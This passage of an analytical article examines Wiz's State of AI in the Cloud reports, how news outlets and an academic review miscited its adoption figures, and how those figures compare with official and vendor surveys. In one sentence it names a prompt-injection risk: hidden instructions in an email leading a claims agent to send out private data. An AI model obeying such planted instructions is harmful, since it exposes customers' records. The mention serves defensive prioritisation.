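Only 13% of respondents used AI-SPM products like Wiz's, far fewer than used AI. That gap shows that security is lagging only if AI-SPM is necessary for security. About half of respondents had secure development processes and 41% kept customers' systems separate from each other, and both measures also protect AI systems. Wiz wrote that such controls can't keep up with AI, but gave no data on whether organizations with AI-SPM had fewer problems.

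The MCP figure, the vibe-coding study and the survey all support the modest claim that some organizations have AI that they haven't secured or don't know about. "Lags" suggests that protection is also growing more slowly than use, and showing that requires at least two measurements of protection, taken at different times. The only security figure with two dates is the one on incidents, which is unconfirmed.

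A rise in the number of exposed systems wouldn't settle the claim either. Suppose that next year 95% of organizations have MCP servers and 4.5% of those have one facing the internet. The exposed share of all organizations would rise from 4% to about 4.3%, even though organizations with MCP servers had become more careful. To test the claim, Wiz would have to publish the exposed share of each technology every year, under a fixed definition. Figures on how long customers take to fix AI-related flaws would also help. So would the exposed share of older technology, such as ordinary databases, because nobody can tell whether 5% is high without a comparison.

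### The advice, and who sells it

The 2026 edition's main recommendations are to keep an inventory of AI, to spread responsibility for it across teams, and to rank problems by what an attacker could reach through them. Corvane Insurance, the invented company with 300 cloud accounts, could apply them as follows.

Its security team would start by listing every AI system, the data each system can read, its permissions and whether outsiders can connect to it. Asking colleagues what they have deployed wouldn't be enough, because they would miss transitive models.

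Then each system needs an owner. At Corvane, programmers might be responsible for their coding assistants, the platform team for agents, and whoever buys a software product for the models inside it. The security team would set common rules, such as requiring a review before any agent changes claims records.

Suppose the inventory reveals two problems. An MCP server is open to the internet but gives access only to published brochures. An agent that outsiders can't connect to reads customers' emails and can open every claim file and send messages. Ranked by reach, the agent is far more urgent, because hidden instructions in one email could make it send out private claims. A list sorted by internet exposure would put the server first. Wiz made a similar point when it announced the Nvidia flaw, calling internet exposure irrelevant to deciding which machines to fix first.

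All of this matches what Wiz sells. Its AI-SPM product produces the inventory, and its sample *AI Security Assessment Report* for customers also gives examples of dangerous combinations of problems. The first recommendation in the 2024 edition links to Wiz's guide to choosing an AI-SPM product, and the 2025 blog post ends by promoting Wiz's own product.

The advice is still sound, because a team can't update or restrict a system it doesn't know exists. *Vibe Coding and the AI Security Governance Gap*, from the professional association ISACA, also warns that most organizations can't see which AI systems and components go into their software. The Microsoft case supports ranking by reach. Microsoft's scanner had found the link, but the company wrongly classed it as a false alarm. Anyone who had checked what the link opened would have seen the backups.

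The case for buying a special product is weaker, and Wiz's own conclusion that AI security is an extension of cloud security doesn't support it. Halden Foods, with three accounts and one forgotten notebook, could follow the advice using its cloud provider's records and a spreadsheet. Corvane would almost certainly need software to track 300 accounts, though not necessarily Wiz's.

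## How the figures have been cited, and how to cite them correctly

Most people who quote the reports probably found them in a news story, usually one that led with one or two percentages. In 2024 the usual figure was the 70% of organizations with managed AI services. Hughes (2024) began with it in *Wiz Report Highlights Surging AI Adoption in Cloud Environments*, a short video for the trade site Cloud Wars. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Azure 'leads the pack' as the top managed AI service* focused its headline on Microsoft and put the 70% just below. SiliconANGLE put Wiz's comparison to Kubernetes, a popular system for running containers, near the top and the 70% further down.

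In 2025, Waters led with the 85% of organizations that had AI of some kind, while Virtualization Review's headline was about DeepSeek and self-hosted models. In 2026, SiliconANGLE led with 81% for managed services and 90% for self-hosted software, as did Techzine's *Wiz: AI is infrastructure, even if not everyone realizes it yet*. IT Industry, a Nordic trade site, highlighted the 68% for transitive models in *Wiz Research: AI usage in cloud environments is becoming increasingly fragmented*.

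For managed services, the adoption figures in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports are 70%, 74% and 81%. The 2025 headline figure of 85% is a different measure, so comparing it with the 2026 headline figure of 81% could wrongly suggest that adoption fell.

### An academic review that doesn't name Wiz

The 2024 figures also appear in the academic literature. *Cloud Platforms for Developing Generative AI Solutions* (Patel, Raut and colleagues, 2024) repeats the 70%, the 39% for Azure AI Services and the 228% growth of Azure OpenAI. It gives no source for any of the three, and none of its 259 references is to Wiz. The figures almost certainly came from Wiz, because the review also repeats a phrase from Wiz's blog, which said that AI "rivals the popularity of managed Kubernetes services".

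Readers of the review therefore can't tell that the numbers describe a security company's 2023 sample. Citing the review for the 70% figure adds no evidence, even though the review looks like a respectable source.

The review also has a table of market shares that gives Azure 39% of the market for AI and machine-learning services. Patel and colleagues credit the table to a news article on the cloud market and a guide to cloud providers. The 39% may be Wiz's figure presented as a market share, or it may be a coincidence, since the table gives Amazon 34% where Wiz had 44%. Wiz's figures are easy to mistake for market shares because they add up to 98%. Of all organizations, 39% used Microsoft's AI services, 44% used Amazon's and 15% used Google's. The total is close to 100% only by chance, since many organizations use more than one of the three.

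### Recurring errors

| Distorted version | What Wiz reported | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Central: OpenAI's SDKs are in over half of environments "throughout the companies questioned" | A scan found the SDKs in about 53% of environments | Wiz's scans found OpenAI or Azure OpenAI SDKs in about 53% of the cloud environments it examined in 2023. |
| Windows Central: Azure has "the lion's share of that market" | 39% of all environments had Azure AI Services | In 2023, 39% of the organizations Wiz scanned had at least one Azure AI service. |
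| SiliconANGLE, 2024: Azure OpenAI had a 228% increase "in new users" | The number of instances grew by 228% | The number of Azure OpenAI instances in Wiz's data more than tripled between June and October 2023. |
| IT Industry: "68 percent of AI usage in the cloud" comes through third-party software | At least 68% of organizations with self-hosted models had some transitive ones | Among organizations with self-hosted models, at least 68% had some that came inside third-party software. |
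| Wiz, on its 2026 web page: 90% of organizations run "self-hosted models" | At least 90% had self-hosted AI software, and at least 63% had self-hosted models | At least 90% of the organizations Wiz scanned had self-hosted AI software, and at least 63% had self-hosted models. |

Calling a scan a survey is probably the most common of these errors. Techopedia wrote of "companies surveyed" in 2024, and IT Industry called the 2026 edition a survey even though it printed most of Wiz's methodology note under the article, omitting the sentence about lower bounds. This matters because questionnaire respondents can be ignorant or exaggerate, whereas the main weakness of a scan is that it can't show whether what it finds is being used. The label is also confusing because Wiz did run a questionnaire in 2025. Techzine distinguished the two and attributed the 25% who lacked visibility to the questionnaire.

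People confuse presence with market share partly because Wiz itself used the phrase "leads the pack". A market share is a provider's share of all spending or use. Suppose Corvane Insurance, the invented company, spends $500,000 a year on Azure OpenAI and $50 on a forgotten SageMaker notebook. Microsoft has 99.99% of Corvane's spending, but a scan counts Corvane once for Microsoft and once for Amazon. Wiz published nothing about spending, so its figures can't show which provider has the largest share of it.

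Some articles claimed more than Wiz's figures support. Windows Report's *Microsoft's Azure is the best managed AI cloud service on the market* treated a count of organizations as a measure of quality. Hughes took the 228% growth as clear proof that Microsoft and OpenAI led in managed AI services, but a service can grow fast and still be small. Wiz found Azure OpenAI in 30% of all environments and SageMaker in 44%. Hughes also reported that "most organizations" were mainly experimenting, but Wiz had written "many" and given a figure of 32%. BTW Media's *Rise of managed AI services in cloud environments* was careful to give Azure's share of both Azure environments (70%) and all environments (39%), but it still described SageMaker as "closely trailing".

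Writers often lose the base of a percentage when they shorten a sentence. IT Industry made this error with the 68% in the opening lines of its article, the part most people read and copy, but gave the correct base further down. Wiz doesn't measure what share of AI *usage* is indirect.

Wiz's 2026 web page says that 80% of organizations have AI extensions for code editors, and its next sentence refers to security weaknesses at one in five organizations "using these platforms". A reader would naturally take "these platforms" to mean the extensions and calculate that 16% of all organizations are affected (0.2 × 80%). But in the report, the one in five is a share of organizations that use vibe-coding platforms, a different group of unknown size.

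Confusing software with models is the most surprising error, because Wiz made it about its own headline figure. An organization can have the software without a model. The Wiz blog post for the same edition has the correct wording, and readers can settle the conflict by checking the report. IT Industry got "software" right but wrote that organizations host it "on-premises", meaning in their own buildings. That is nearly the opposite of what a scan of cloud accounts could find, and it may be a translation error.

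Two of the 2026 stories show that a short article can keep the caveats. SiliconANGLE wrote of "observed environments", gave the right base for the 68% and said that Wiz's figures were lower bounds and not a measure of global adoption. Its only error on these points was to give the 5% with internet-facing MCP servers as a share of all environments rather than of those with MCP servers. Techzine got that base right too, and kept "at least" in front of most of the adoption figures. SiliconANGLE's 2024 story was much less careful, applying the 70% to cloud environments "up and running today".

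### Comparing 81% with official surveys

Official surveys of businesses give much lower rates than Wiz. In the United States, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the same survey, shows 24.6% by early October 2026. In the European Union, 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023, according to TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), which summarizes a report by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

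None of this contradicts Wiz's 81%, because the surveys measure something else.

The populations are different. The Census Bureau's sample represents American businesses of all sizes, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). A hairdresser with two assistants counts as much as a bank, and probably has no cloud account for Wiz to scan. But the Census figure for firms with at least 250 employees is still only 40.7%, averaged over the six surveys up to October 2026, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). Counting only large firms therefore closes less than a third of the gap to 81%.

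Counting workers instead of firms can also change the result. If nine firms have five employees each and don't use AI, and a tenth has 955 employees and does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 95.5% of the workers are at a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. Allen also cites a survey of executives in which the weighted figure was 78%. That figure is a share of workers, whereas Wiz's 81% gives every organization the same weight, so the 78% does not confirm it.

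The definitions differ most of all. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. The forgotten notebook at the invented Halden Foods would count for Wiz but not for the Census Bureau, while staff using ChatGPT in a browser would count only for the Census Bureau. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". When the wording changed, the rate for manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling. Willison's chart marks the old and new series as not comparable, and the same warning would suit some of Wiz's categories.

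Adoption figures also depend on who answers the survey. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so adoption can be high even when use is very light.

Data on a company's customers can also be labeled too broadly. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, about twice the Census figure for roughly the same weeks. The data apparently come from Ramp, which provides company payment cards. If so, "all businesses" probably means Ramp's customers, just as Wiz's "organizations" means the organizations Wiz scans.

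For firms in general, the Census and Eurostat figures are the ones to cite.

### Comparing Wiz with other security companies

Orca Security's figures are a closer match to Wiz's, because Orca also scans its customers' clouds. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) at least discloses its sample size and period, which are more than 1,200 organizations in the second quarter of 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, republished the post, but citations should name Orca, which did the research.

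Orca found Azure OpenAI at just over half of the organizations that use Azure, up from 39% in its 2024 report. Wiz had already reported 54% in its 2024 edition. Orca's 2026 figure for Google's Vertex AI is 32% of Google Cloud customers. More than two years earlier, Wiz had reported 44%, although its figure included an older Google service. Either Wiz's customers adopted AI sooner or Wiz counts more generously. Two companies using similar methods can differ by as much as two years' growth, which is a good reason not to combine their figures into one trend.

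The published figures for AI agents measure different things. Wiz found self-hosted agent technologies at 57% of organizations. Orca's similar figure, 56%, is for agent frameworks and covers only AI adopters, a smaller group. Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, gives a figure of 99%. It comes from a questionnaire in which Palo Alto Networks, another security company, asked 2,800 security executives and practitioners whether they used agents in their development pipelines, the automated steps that test and release software. Respondents could presumably say yes even if their only agents ran on another company's computers, and Wiz's 57% leaves those agents out.

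Exposure rates are even harder to compare, because each company picks a different weakness:

- Wiz found that 5% of organizations with MCP servers had one reachable from the internet (telemetry).
- Orca found that 29.5% of AI adopters had at least one AI password or key stored insecurely (telemetry).
- Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) gives 18% as the share of organizations where Amazon's AI services could take on far more permissions than they need (no stated method, but almost certainly scans, since few people could answer such a question from memory).
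- Two in five organizations told Palo Alto Networks that they couldn't reconstruct what an AI agent had done (questionnaire).

These numbers don't show that stored keys are a bigger danger than open servers, or that Orca's customers are more careless than Wiz's. Wiz's 2026 edition warned about agents with too many permissions but gave no number, so Tenable's 18% is useful alongside it as a rough indication of how common a related problem is.

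It is also easy to cite the wrong source if you remember only "81%". Wiz's 2026 edition reports 81% for managed AI services, its 2024 edition reports 81% for managed Kubernetes, and Orca reports 81% for organizations running AI packages with a known vulnerability.

### A checklist for citing the reports

1. Name the edition, and take the number from the report itself if possible. Wiz's web pages and blog posts sometimes disagree with it or with each other.
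2. Give the collection period. It is 2023 for the 2024 edition and 2025 for the 2026 edition. Wiz gives none for the 2025 edition, so write "published in early 2025".
3. State the base: all organizations, or only those with self-hosted models, MCP servers or a certain provider.
4. Keep "at least" where Wiz has it, and use Wiz's category. "Has" is safer than "uses" or "depends on".
5. Explain that the organizations are ones Wiz scans, almost certainly its customers, and not a sample of all firms.

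A sentence that follows the list might read, "In the 2026 edition of *State of AI in the Cloud*, which covers data from 2025, Wiz found that at least 63% of the organizations it scanned, probably all of them Wiz customers, had self-hosted AI models."
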